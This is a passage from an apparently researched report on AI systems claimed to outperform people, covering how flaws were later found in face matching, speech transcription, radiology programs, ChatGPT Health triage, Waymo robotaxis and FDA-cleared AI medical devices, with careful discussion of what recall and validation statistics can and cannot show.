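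The threshold was also at issue when the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested Amazon's Rekognition, which wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to mugshots of other people. Amazon replied that the ACLU had used the default threshold of 80%, which suits tasks such as finding celebrities on social media, and that its documentation recommended 99% for police work. The ACLU answered that a product with inaccurate default settings and little guidance was itself dangerous. Amazon's objection makes the test weaker evidence about users who follow the documentation, but the result is still relevant to police forces that keep the default.

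By March 2026, the United States had at least nine documented wrongful arrests after a false match, mostly of Black people. Police mistakes contributed to many of them. In one case, investigators relied on a dark surveillance picture and did not check the suspect's alibi.

### Speech recognition outside the benchmark

In 2016 Microsoft claimed that its research system matched professional transcribers on a standard collection of telephone calls. In 2020 a team led by Allison Koenecke tested speech services sold by several large technology companies, including Microsoft and IBM, on recorded interviews. Every service made substantially more mistakes for Black speakers than for white speakers. The study did not test the 2016 system, so it did not refute Microsoft's claim, but it showed that customers could not rely on similar accuracy for every speaker.

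Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding disparities*, tested transcription of patients talking with nurses who visited them at home. Amazon's general transcription service had a median word error rate of 50% for Black patients and 33% for white patients, according to *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era*.

Both rates are far above the 5.8% in the parity claim. Background noise and medical terms make such recordings difficult, so most of the increase probably comes from distribution shift that affects all patients, with a further penalty for Black patients. The gap between the groups does not measure how well professional transcribers would have done on the same recordings.

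*Exploring racial and gender disparities in voice biometrics* tested a Microsoft service that identifies people by voice and reported 78% accuracy for white speakers, 70% for Latino, 66% for Black and 61% for Asian speakers. But the service could handle only 24 people at a time, and a sample that small may not reflect the wider groups.

Some developers have studied the problem themselves. A team that included researchers at Google described how speech recognition errors made African American users feel like outsiders (Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues, 2021, *I don’t Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*).

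### X-rays and eye photographs

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted that the technology would outperform radiologists within five years. The CheXNet claim about pneumonia followed in 2017. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues found that models trained to detect pneumonia often did worse on X-rays from hospitals that had supplied no training data. The models could also identify which hospital an image came from, which helps them predict pneumonia when one hospital has many more pneumonia patients than another. Zech's team tested research models it had trained itself, so there was no commercial product to correct.

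In 2016 Google researchers reported that their program for detecting diabetic eye disease graded photographs of the retina about as well as eye specialists. Emma Beede and colleagues, also at Google, later observed its use in clinics in Thailand. They reported in 2020 that nurses often could not take photographs clear enough for the program to accept, and that slow internet connections delayed results. The 2016 study could not have revealed either problem, because it used existing photographs.

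After Hinton's deadline had passed, a British team gave the same X-rays to 26 radiologists and to Smarturgences, a program from the French company Milvue (Shelmerdine, Martin and colleagues, 2022, *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists*). Milvue had sold the program since February 2020, and more than ten institutions in Europe were using it.

The X-rays came from ten mock versions of one part of the British qualifying exam for radiologists. A candidate reads 30 X-rays, about half of them normal, in 35 minutes and needs 27 right answers to pass. All 26 radiologists had passed the real exam within the past year. The program did not read 41 of the 300 X-rays, mostly because Milvue had not designed it for skulls, spines or abdomens, so its score depends on how an examiner marks those 41.

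| Treatment of the unread X-rays | Program's score |
|---|---|
| Left out | 79.5% |
| Counted as if it had answered "normal" | 77.3% |
| Counted as if it had answered "abnormal" | 73.7% |
| Counted as wrong | 68.7% |

The radiologists averaged 84.8% on the X-rays the program could read and 85.2% on all 300. Even under the rule most favorable to it, the program ranked 26th out of 27 and passed two of the ten exams, while the average radiologist passed four.

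Most of the difference between the program and the radiologists came from false alarms. On the X-rays it could read, the program caught 83.6% of the abnormal ones, and the radiologists caught 84.1%. But the program cleared only 75.2% of the normal ones, compared with the radiologists' 87.3%. If a hospital ignored the findings that the program marked as uncertain, the program would clear 90.4% of the normal X-rays but catch only 66.7% of the abnormal ones.

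The program also made mistakes that radiologists rarely make. It was wrong on 14 of the 148 X-rays that more than 90% of radiologists got right. It reported a broken upper arm in a child whose X-ray all 26 radiologists called normal, and it twice missed a fracture of the same foot bone that all 26 had seen. But it was right on half of the 20 X-rays that most radiologists got wrong, especially those of hands and feet. These results suggest it could help a doctor who checks its answers.

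The mock exams were probably harder than the real ones, and nobody supervised the radiologists, some of whom may have been distracted. Shelmerdine and colleagues stress that Milvue never intended the program to work alone. The result is evidence against Hinton's forecast only for this product and version, and not against a claim by Milvue that its program outperformed radiologists.

### ChatGPT Health and emergencies

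Language models score well on medical exams, but patients ask chatbots different questions, such as whether to go to hospital tonight. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health to the public on 7 January 2026. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested the product's triage advice, which covers how urgently a patient needs care.

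The researchers wrote 30 patient cases, each in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that also included test results or examination findings. They submitted each version 16 times, varying details such as race, sex or a relative's opinion, which gave 960 answers. Each time, the program had to choose one of four levels of urgency. Three physicians had independently set the right level from clinical guidelines. The table covers the half of the answers for which only one level was right.

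| Right advice | Answers | Correct | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% | Too urgent |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | Few errors |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | Mixed |
| Go to the emergency department | 64 | 48.4% | Not urgent enough |

News reports emphasised that the program underrated more than half of emergencies, but that figure comes from only two medical problems. The program underrated a severe asthma attack in 28 of 32 answers and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, in 5 of 32. In a supplementary test of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta, it did not underrate the emergency in any of 128 answers. Across all six problems, the program underrated the emergency in 33 of 192 answers, or 17%. Both percentages depend on the choice of cases, so neither is an estimate of how often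 the program misses emergencies among its users.

The asthma failure is still serious. The program identified rising carbon dioxide, an early sign that the patient was not breathing well enough, but gave it little weight because the patient could still speak in full sentences. Ramaswamy and colleagues write that no experienced clinician would delay care in such a case, although they did not ask a separate group of doctors to answer the same questions.

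A second fault was that the program did not consistently display a crisis-line banner in cases involving suicide risk. In one case, the banner appeared in all 16 answers when the description contained only symptoms, but in none of the 16 when it also included normal laboratory results, although the patient's risk was the same. Across 14 versions of such cases, the banner appeared in only four. This is clearer evidence of a fault than the triage percentages, because irrelevant information reliably switched off a safety feature.

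A relative's reassurance had a smaller effect than the headline odds ratio of 11.7 might suggest. In cases where two levels were acceptable, it raised the share of changed answers from 3.3% to 13.3%, and 30 of the 32 changed answers were still acceptable. Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant effect of race or sex, but their data were too sparse to rule one out.

OpenAI welcomed independent research but said that the study did not reflect typical use and that the company continually updates the model, according to NDTV's *ChatGPT Health Under-Assesses Emergencies, Big Study Warns Of Safety Risks*. The objection about typical use has some merit, because a real user could ask follow-up questions and the program could give conditional advice instead of choosing one of four letters. But real users also leave out symptoms, which could make its advice worse.

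CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* reports that in July 2026 OpenAI announced Health in ChatGPT, a space for sharing medical records. Running the original 960 questions again, unlike adding features, would show whether the company has fixed the asthma advice or the crisis banner.

### Other tests of medical chatbots

Results vary with the product and the task. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* compared triage decisions by ChatGPT 4o, Grok 3 and nurses with those of physicians for about 1,500 children. Agreement with the physicians was 76.1% for ChatGPT, 53.1% for the nurses and 47.0% for Grok. ChatGPT did better than the nurses by this measure, but the study could not show it outperforming physicians, because their decisions were the standard for a correct answer.

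Crisis advice was also weak in a second test. In *Large language models for late-life depression*, ChatGPT gave a complete crisis response in 12 of 30 answers, Gemini in 8 and the Chinese chatbot Doubao in 4. ChatGPT recommended too little urgency in 10% of answers, Gemini in 16% and Doubao in 22%. These were general chatbots, so the results cannot show whether ChatGPT Health had improved.

*Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found that tools underrated urgency in 2% to 17.2% of assessments. The studies defined this error differently, which may explain part of the range. No study reported a serious adverse event attributable to a tool, but studies of this size could easily miss a rare one.

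### Time from claim or release to discovery

The intervals below end when researchers published their findings. The intervals for face matching, speech and eye disease start from a claim about the task, and those for the other products start from the product's release.

| Task or product | Start | Findings published | Interval | Known response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face matching | 2014 | December 2019 | About 5 years | Some companies reduced the differences |
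| Speech transcription | 2016 | 2020 | About 4 years | A large gap remained in one service in 2024 |
| Diabetic eye disease, Google | 2016 | 2020 | About 4 years | Google published the problems itself |
| X-rays, Smarturgences | February 2020 | December 2022 | Almost 3 years | Unknown |
| ChatGPT Health | January 2026 | February 2026 | 47 days | OpenAI disputed how typical the test was |

Gender Shades does not fit this table because the companies whose services it tested had made no accuracy claim and the services had no common release date. The corrections that followed it are the best documented of the cases here.

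Ramaswamy and colleagues submitted their paper eight days after the launch of ChatGPT Health. They could write test cases in advance and enter them without a hospital's cooperation. Intervals were longer in other fields, but this does not mean that the flaws were harder to find, because in several of those fields nobody had yet run the relevant test.

### Why audits give no overall failure rate

Auditors choose both the products and the cases they test them on. Buolamwini and Gebru picked services with public demonstrations, and Shelmerdine and colleagues picked the only commercial program they found that could read both chests and bones. The share of flawed products among those tested therefore can't be taken as the share on the market.

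Reassuring results, too, apply only to the kinds of cases tested. Testing ChatGPT Health on only the four textbook emergencies would have revealed no triage errors, and testing the three gender classifiers on only lighter-skinned men would have revealed almost no errors.

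## The case of Waymo's robotaxis

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has offered the public rides in cars without drivers since 2020. It says its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and the evidence for that is good. But in December 2025 it recalled the software in 3,067 cars because some had driven past stopped school buses while children were getting on or off.

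### The claim about injury crashes

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. On its safety page, Waymo compares their crash rates with those of human drivers in the same places, counting crashes regardless of who was at fault.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human baseline, per million miles | Difference |
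|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Over the whole distance, Waymo's cars had about 182 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,023. They had about 3 crashes that caused serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. Because three is such a small number, the true reduction in these serious crashes could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%.

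Waymo's safety advantage over human drivers varies by place and type of crash. Its injury crash rate was 90% below the human rate in San Francisco but 65% below it in Los Angeles. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, against 404 expected at the human rate, but 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, against 169 expected.

### How Waymo builds the human baseline

Waymo counts its own crashes using the reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. For human drivers, it uses state records of crashes reported to the police and estimates of the miles people drove in the same counties. It leaves out freeways and counts only passenger vehicles.

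Crashes are more common in dense parts of a city, so Waymo weights the human crash rate by where its own cars drive. It also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. An average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, and the human mileage includes every vehicle's miles, so counting each crash once would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

Another adjustment accounts for crashes that people never report. NHTSA estimates that police records miss 32% of injury crashes, and correcting for this raises the human injury rate by almost half. Without the correction, Waymo's reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. The airbag figures show an 82% reduction even without such a correction.

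The baseline covers all human driving, including driving by people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Waymo says it lacks the mileage data to calculate a crash rate for sober drivers or for taxi drivers. It also cannot adjust for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. Waymo therefore claims that its cars crash less than human drivers overall, which is a weaker claim than that they crash less than sober, attentive drivers.

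Waymo did the analysis itself and published the method in three peer-reviewed papers, the latest of which covers 56.7 million miles, about a fifth of the current total. It also publishes its mileage and a list of the crashes it counted, so that others can repeat the calculation. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that independent analyses by the news site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI supported the claim that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. On Waymo's page, David Zuby of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety praises the company for making detailed data public, but this does not confirm its results. *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that some safety advocates call the data incomplete.

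Waymo's lead over human drivers is too large for any one of these choices to explain. The estimated human injury rate would have to be more than five times the true rate for the difference to disappear.

### Stopped school buses in Atlanta and Austin

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out (CBS News, *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025). In September 2025, the Atlanta television station WXIA-TV broadcast a video of a Waymo car driving around such a bus.

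NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes the 22 September incident. The car came out of a side street on the right of the bus and stopped. It then drove around the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and continued past the stop arm on the other side. NHTSA opened an inquiry on 17 October based on this one report. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and the agency thought similar incidents had very likely happened before.

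School officials soon reported more cases of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses. Atlanta's public schools had recorded six since May, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta* (2025). The Austin Independent School District in Texas had counted 19 since its school year began in August. In one Austin case, the car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

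Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the recall form it submitted to NHTSA. Its software has features that keep the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. The software then sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus, and moved the car on while the bus's lights were still flashing.

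The fault probably does not account for every incident. Atlanta's count starts in May, three months before the release. Waymo linked only 12 traffic citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, while Austin alone had recorded 19 violations by 20 November.

### The disputed fix

Waymo installed a corrective update in all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November. On 20 November the Austin district's lawyer wrote that five violations had occurred since Waymo announced the update on 5 November, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Some of those cars may not have had the update yet. The district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law.

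Four days later, the head of NHTSA's defects office asked Waymo whether it would suspend service at those times, whether it had a fix, and whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo's safety board decided on 2 December to issue a recall. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reported that the company would not suspend service. The recall, filed on 10 December, made no changes to the cars because they already had the update it registered.

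Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, said the update had improved performance around school buses "to a level better than human drivers", according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). In early December the Austin school district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for a four-hour test with two of its cars. But further violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January brought Austin's total to 24, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026). Waymo replied that it had seen "material improvement" since the update.

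The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, opened its own investigation on 23 January 2026, although there had been no crash. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of the incident on 12 January. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out.

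The November update could not have prevented this, because the car had stopped correctly and a person gave the wrong answer. Like the patches to KataGo, the update corrected one cause of a failure but left another in place.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA closed its first inquiry and opened a recall query, which examines whether a recall's remedy was adequate. The query covers 2,895 cars. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that NHTSA is keeping the total number confidential.

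The update did not end the violations, but it may have made them less frequent. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the fix was complete, and almost a year passed between the fix and the recall query. Most of the incidents could therefore have happened after the fix even if the weekly rate had dropped. Austin recorded 19 violations in roughly the first three months of its school year and five in the next eight weeks. That looks like an improvement, but the eight weeks included holidays and the numbers are small.

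Waymo said in November 2026 that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. If so, the later changes may have worked better than the first one. But Waymo's cars can pass a school bus illegally without getting a citation, as happened in the first incident that the company traced to the fault. Schools were also closed for part of that period.

### Why the crash rate did not register the flaw

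Waymo's injury rate is the number of injury crashes per mile driven, so driving past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone does not raise it. Waymo reported no collisions from this fault, so the rate would have been the same however many buses its cars had passed.

The measure counts only crashes as errors, so these violations, unlike a rare slice in the slice formula, add nothing to the overall rate. A larger sample would not change that unless one of the violations led to an injury.

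Even then, the published figures would hardly have changed. Waymo's cars had seven crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with about 93 expected from human drivers. One more such crash would have lowered the reduction from 93% to 91%.

The lack of collisions is also weak evidence that the passes posed little danger to children. By the end of January 2026, Austin had recorded 24 illegal passes and Atlanta nine; the Atlanta figure comes from *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026). By the 3/n rule, 33 passes without a collision rule out only a collision risk above about 9% per pass. The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* (2026) reports that children were visible in seven of the first 22 Austin videos.

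In a separate incident on 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who had run into the street from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo said its car had braked from about 17 to under 6 miles per hour, and estimated from a model that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. NHTSA is investigating. Even if Waymo is right that its software did better than a person would have, the collision counts against it in the injury rate, which does not include the school bus violations.

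The mileage total also combines many versions of the software. At two million miles a week, Waymo's cars drove about 18 million miles between mid-September and 17 November 2025, or 7% of the total through June 2026. Most of the safety record therefore comes from software released before or after the faulty version.

A better measure would be the number of illegal passes per thousand encounters with stopped school buses, for Waymo's cars and human drivers. Waymo has said that its cars safely handle thousands of school bus encounters a week, and before deciding on the recall, its safety board looked at how often people pass buses illegally. But the recall report gives neither rate, so nobody can use it to check the claim that the updated software does better than people.

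Human drivers also pass school buses illegally. Six vehicles passed the bus in Austin on 12 January, and five were ordinary passenger vehicles. Austin's school police had issued more than 7,000 citations for the offence, so Waymo's 24 were about a third of one percent. Travis Pickford, the assistant chief, replied that about 98% of those cited in the first semester did not get a second citation. His comparison puts Waymo at a disadvantage because its fleet drives many more miles than any one person. But Waymo can correct the software in every car at once, which makes repeated violations harder to excuse. This report treats the failure as a serious flaw because it led to a recall, whether or not Waymo's cars passed buses more often than people did.

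### Cameras meant for other drivers

Waymo found part of the problem itself. Its fleet monitoring detected an incident on 22 September in which a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus and then drove on. In October its engineers noticed that such incidents were becoming more common and traced them to the August release.

Most of the outside evidence came from people who had not set out to test Waymo's cars. In 2024 the Austin school district put cameras on all 519 of its buses to catch drivers who pass them illegally. Software selects possible violations, staff at the camera company BusPatrol review the clips, and the school police decide whether to mail a citation to the vehicle's registered owner, which in some cases was Waymo.

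The district wanted to protect its students and enforce the law, and it already had the equipment and a reason to watch every video. Its records mattered most after the update, when NHTSA and the public could use them to check Waymo's statement that the problem was fixed. Before the district's letter of 20 November, Waymo had already decided to correct the software, but it decided on a recall only after that letter and NHTSA's questions. This sequence suggests that outside pressure contributed to the recall, though Waymo has not said so.

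This case is well documented because Austin had many cameras, and a city with few might have recorded almost nothing. The case therefore cannot show how common such faults are in robotaxis, let alone in other machine-learning systems. It also does not show that Waymo's competitors handle school buses any better.

### Flooded roads and closed freeways

Waymo filed another recall on 30 April 2026, for 3,791 cars, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*. On roads with higher speed limits, the software could slow a car for standing water but still drive into it, which can cause a loss of control. Waymo had reviewed such situations after an empty car entered a flooded lane in San Antonio during a storm, injuring no one. It tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps as a temporary measure, but was still developing a full remedy when NHTSA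 (2026) acknowledged the recall.

This flaw would not have affected the injury rate either. It came to light through a single conspicuous incident with one of Waymo's own cars, whereas an outsider had to collect a series of incidents to reveal the school bus violations.

In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars that could drive into closed construction zones on freeways, after more than a dozen such incidents in California and Arizona, according to Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026). That correction also proved insufficient, and in November California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways because of repeated incidents in construction zones. The company then stopped using freeways nationwide. On 19 November it filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where police direct traffic by hand, as The Straits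 Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports. Waymo's published comparison of its cars with human drivers covers only surface streets, so it provides no evidence about their safety on freeways.

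## How often serious flaws are found

The cases described so far are not a random sample, so they cannot show how common serious flaws are. To measure the rate properly, researchers would list systems said to outperform people before anyone knew which would fail, then follow and test them all in the same way. If the true rate were 20%, the estimate from a study of 100 systems would usually be within about eight percentage points of it.

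Nobody appears to have published a study of how often serious flaws are found in these systems after release. Tedeschi, Declerck and colleagues reviewed the SuperGLUE language tests and systematically examined a set of claims of superhuman performance, but they did not follow the systems after release. The closest evidence comes from medicine. The US regulator keeps a list of AI products and a register of recalls, and reviewers have collected many tests of scan-reading programs at hospitals new to them.

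### Recalls of AI medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of the AI-enabled medical devices it has allowed onto the market. Nearly all came through a route called 510(k), which requires the manufacturer to show that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale but does not require tests on patients. Because the list includes devices with no known problems, it can be used to calculate what share of devices have been found to have flaws, which is not possible with a collection of famous failures.

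In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) checked 950 devices against the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them, or 6.3%. The 60 devices accounted for 182 recall events, 79 of which (43%) came within a year of clearance. Lee and colleagues counted a recall once for each device it covered, so the number of recalled devices is a better guide to how common flaws are than the number of events.

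Many of the devices were new, so there had been little time for recalls. Lee and colleagues allowed for this with a Kaplan-Meier estimate, which at each point in time counts only the devices still under observation. They estimated that 3.4% of devices have a recall within one year, 6.5% within three years and 8.2% within five. The risk was highest in the first year, then fell to about 1.6% a year over the next two years and 0.9% a year over the two after that.

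A second study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), found fewer recalls, with 43 of 903 devices recalled, or 4.8%. The median time from authorization to recall was 458 days. A quarter of the recalled devices were recalled in under 263 days, and another quarter after more than 1,092 days, or about three years.

The median probably understates the usual delay. A device that reached the market in mid-2023 counted only if it was recalled within about 14 months, before the study period ended. The same effect may partly explain why Lee and colleagues report that the share of recalls in the first year was about double the share for 510(k) devices in general. The AI list is recent, and many of the later recalls of its devices have not happened yet.

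### Why the two counts differ

Ren and colleagues took their list of devices and recalls from *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025). That dataset covers devices on the FDA's website up to 31 August 2024, and its recall details come from the site's entry for each device. Lee and colleagues searched the recall database itself, almost three months later.

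The later search found 17 more recalled devices than the earlier one. If the longer list includes every device on the shorter one, it adds 47 devices. These are unlikely to account for the whole increase, since manufacturers would have had to recall more than a third of them. The rest presumably comes from recalls filed that autumn and from differences in how the teams matched recalls to devices. The two studies cover largely the same products, so they do not independently confirm each other.

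Both shares are lower than the figure for ordinary devices. Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, found that 10.7% of the 510(k) devices the FDA cleared from 2008 to 2017 had been recalled, as had 16.1% of radiology devices. But they followed every device for at least two years and some for twelve, so the comparison does not show that AI devices are safer. The raw share for AI devices could even fall as the list grows, because the newest devices have had almost no time to be recalled. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026) gives a total over 40% higher than Lee and colleagues had.

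### What the recalls were for

A recall meets the second criterion for a serious flaw because it is a correction registered with a regulator, but the reason for it may be unrelated to how well a program does its task. For example, a manufacturer may recall a scanner because a part overheats, even if the software reads the images correctly.

Ren and colleagues give recall figures for several groups of devices:

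| Group | Devices | Recalled | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 664 | 14 | 2.1% |
| Software with hardware | 239 | 29 | 12.1% |
| Clinical study reported | 505 | 13 | 2.6% |
| No clinical study | 218 | 17 | 7.8% |
| Unclear whether there was a study | 180 | 13 | 7.2% |

Devices with hardware made up about a quarter of the list but two-thirds of the recalled devices. Most systems said to outperform people at reading images or answering questions are software alone, so the share of software-only devices recalled, 2.1%, is more relevant to them. That figure is based on only 14 recalls, so the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 1.3% to 3.5%.

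*Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) examined 162 recalls from a list of 878 AI devices. Manufacturers blamed software design for 42% of the recalls and device design for 8%, and were still investigating another 23%. Among 510(k) recalls in general, software design accounted for only 7%. However, "software design" covers the whole program, including the parts that store images or send results, not only the part that learned from examples.

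Lee and colleagues sorted recalls by effect instead of cause. They classed 109 of the 182 events as diagnostic or measurement errors, a category closer to failure at the task. But a bad sensor or a faulty chemical can also make a device give a wrong measurement. Neither study separates the learned model's mistakes from other faults in the medical product.

Ren and colleagues write that problems with how people used the devices triggered recalls most often, but their data do not establish this. Of the 43 recalled devices, 12 also had a usage problem reported in a safety database, which does not show whether that problem led to the recall. In Chen and colleagues' data, manufacturers attributed only 2 of 162 recalls to errors in use.

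### Recalls with and without clinical studies

The raw recall rate was 7.8% for devices with no clinical study and 2.6% for devices with one, which fits the idea that testing on patients before release prevents flaws.

The difference became much smaller when Ren and colleagues adjusted for other features, including hardware. They used a hazard ratio, which compares the risk of recall at any given moment between two groups. Devices with missing information about clinical studies had a ratio of 1.39 compared with devices that had a clinical study. The 95% interval was 0.84 to 3.52, which includes 1, the value that would mean no effect.

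For a typical radiology device with hardware, the model predicted a one-year recall risk of 3.7% (interval 1.2% to 12.7%) if the device had a clinical study and 4.9% (1.6% to 16.8%) if it had none. The intervals mostly overlap, but Ren and colleagues still describe missing evidence as a risk factor because they required only an 80% probability that the ratio was above 1.

Lee and colleagues found firmer evidence, estimating that the odds of recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported validation, with an interval from 1.6 to 4.7 that excludes no effect. They adjusted for the type of company, the medical specialty and whether clearance came before or after the start of 2020, but not for hardware. Ren and colleagues' raw figures give an odds ratio of about 3.2, so the two datasets roughly agree before any adjustment for hardware.

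That makes hardware a plausible explanation for much of the raw difference. If makers of scanners and monitors reported clinical studies less often, their devices would raise the untested group's recall rate for reasons unrelated to testing. Part of the reduction may also come from the statistical method. Ren and colleagues had more than 30 candidate factors and only 43 recalls, and they used a model that pulls weak effects towards zero, so a moderate benefit of clinical studies would be hard to detect.

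A newer project, *PROACTIVE-AI* (2026), trained a program to predict recalls and found that the number of patients in clinical trials was the most influential feature. *PROACTIVE-AI* presents this as agreement between two independent methods, but it built its program on the dataset of Lee and colleagues, so both methods rely on the same evidence.

Recall rates are hard to interpret as a measure of quality, as the records of riskier devices show. Devices in the FDA's highest risk class normally need premarket approval, which requires a clinical trial. Dubin and colleagues found that manufacturers recalled 27.1% of the devices with this approval, compared with 10.7% of 510(k) devices. Devices in the highest risk class can do more harm when they fail, and regulators and manufacturers watch them more closely after release. These differences, rather than the trials, probably explain the higher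 recall rate. *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* (Craven, 2026) reports a similar pattern from a newer study of high-risk therapeutic devices. More than a third had serious recalls, which were more common among devices with a compulsory follow-up study.

Lee and colleagues found that recalls were most strongly associated with the maker being listed on a stock exchange. Listed companies made 53% of the AI devices but accounted for 92% of the recall events. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. Closer attention may also explain the difference, since large companies may sell more units, giving more people the chance to notice and report a fault.

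### Programs tested at new hospitals

External validation, which tests a finished system on data from places that supplied none of its training data, can find flaws without anyone complaining. Kelly, Judge and colleagues (2022), in *Radiology artificial intelligence*, reviewed 535 studies from 2015 to 2019 of scan-reading programs. In 109 of them, researchers had tested the program at an outside institution, and 77 allowed a direct comparison with the original result.

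Performance fell by 6% on average across the 77 programs, with results ranging from a gain of 4% to a loss of 44%. Seventeen programs (22%) lost more than 10%. The average mixes several kinds of score, such as accuracy and the overlap between two outlines of a tumour, so it is a better guide to the general pattern than to the loss to expect from any one program.

Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022), in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, reviewed programs that had all undergone external validation. The review covered 86 programs from 83 studies. Over 80% did worse on the outside data, and 24% did substantially worse, according to AuntMinnie's *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?*

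*Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025) defines a substantial fall as a loss of at least 0.10 in the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the chance that a program gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. A loss of 0.10 is a fifth of the range between guessing (0.5) and perfect ranking (1).

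In both reviews, somewhat under a quarter of the programs lost a lot of performance at a new site. The reviews probably include some of the same studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

Suleman and colleagues looked for more recent evidence, from January 2022 to June 2025, and found only six studies that met their criteria. The median fall in AUC was about 0.03. The review is too small to show that programs have improved, and its main table mistakenly lists a program for scans of the nose and throat as a detector of prostate cancer.

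One of the six studies found a large problem that is not apparent from the modest average. A program that looks for broken necks on CT scans found 85% of fractures in its original test and 86% in a group of older trauma patients. But it correctly cleared only 70% of uninjured patients in the older group, down from 94%, so false alarms were five times as common. The 70% figure is based on only 50 uninjured patients, so the true share could be between about 56% and 81%.

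These drops in performance don't show how many programs had serious flaws. Most of the programs were research models, and one that beat doctors by a wide margin could lose 6% and still be ahead. Doctors may also do worse with unfamiliar patients, much as the professional transcribers made more mistakes on calls between friends and family. Kelly and colleagues found that only 31% of the studies compared the program with radiologists alone, so for most of these programs nobody knows whether they ever outperformed people.

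Kelly and colleagues also suspect publication bias. So many programs scored highly, in both internal and outside tests, that some poor results may never have been published. If so, the true drops in performance are larger than the published ones. About two-thirds of the 535 studies had no outside test, so the size of any drop in those studies is unknown.

### Incident databases

Incident databases give more detail about failures than recall registers do, but most lack the total number of systems needed to calculate a failure rate. The AI Incident Database, for example, is a public collection of reports of harm involving AI systems and does not list systems that caused no harm.

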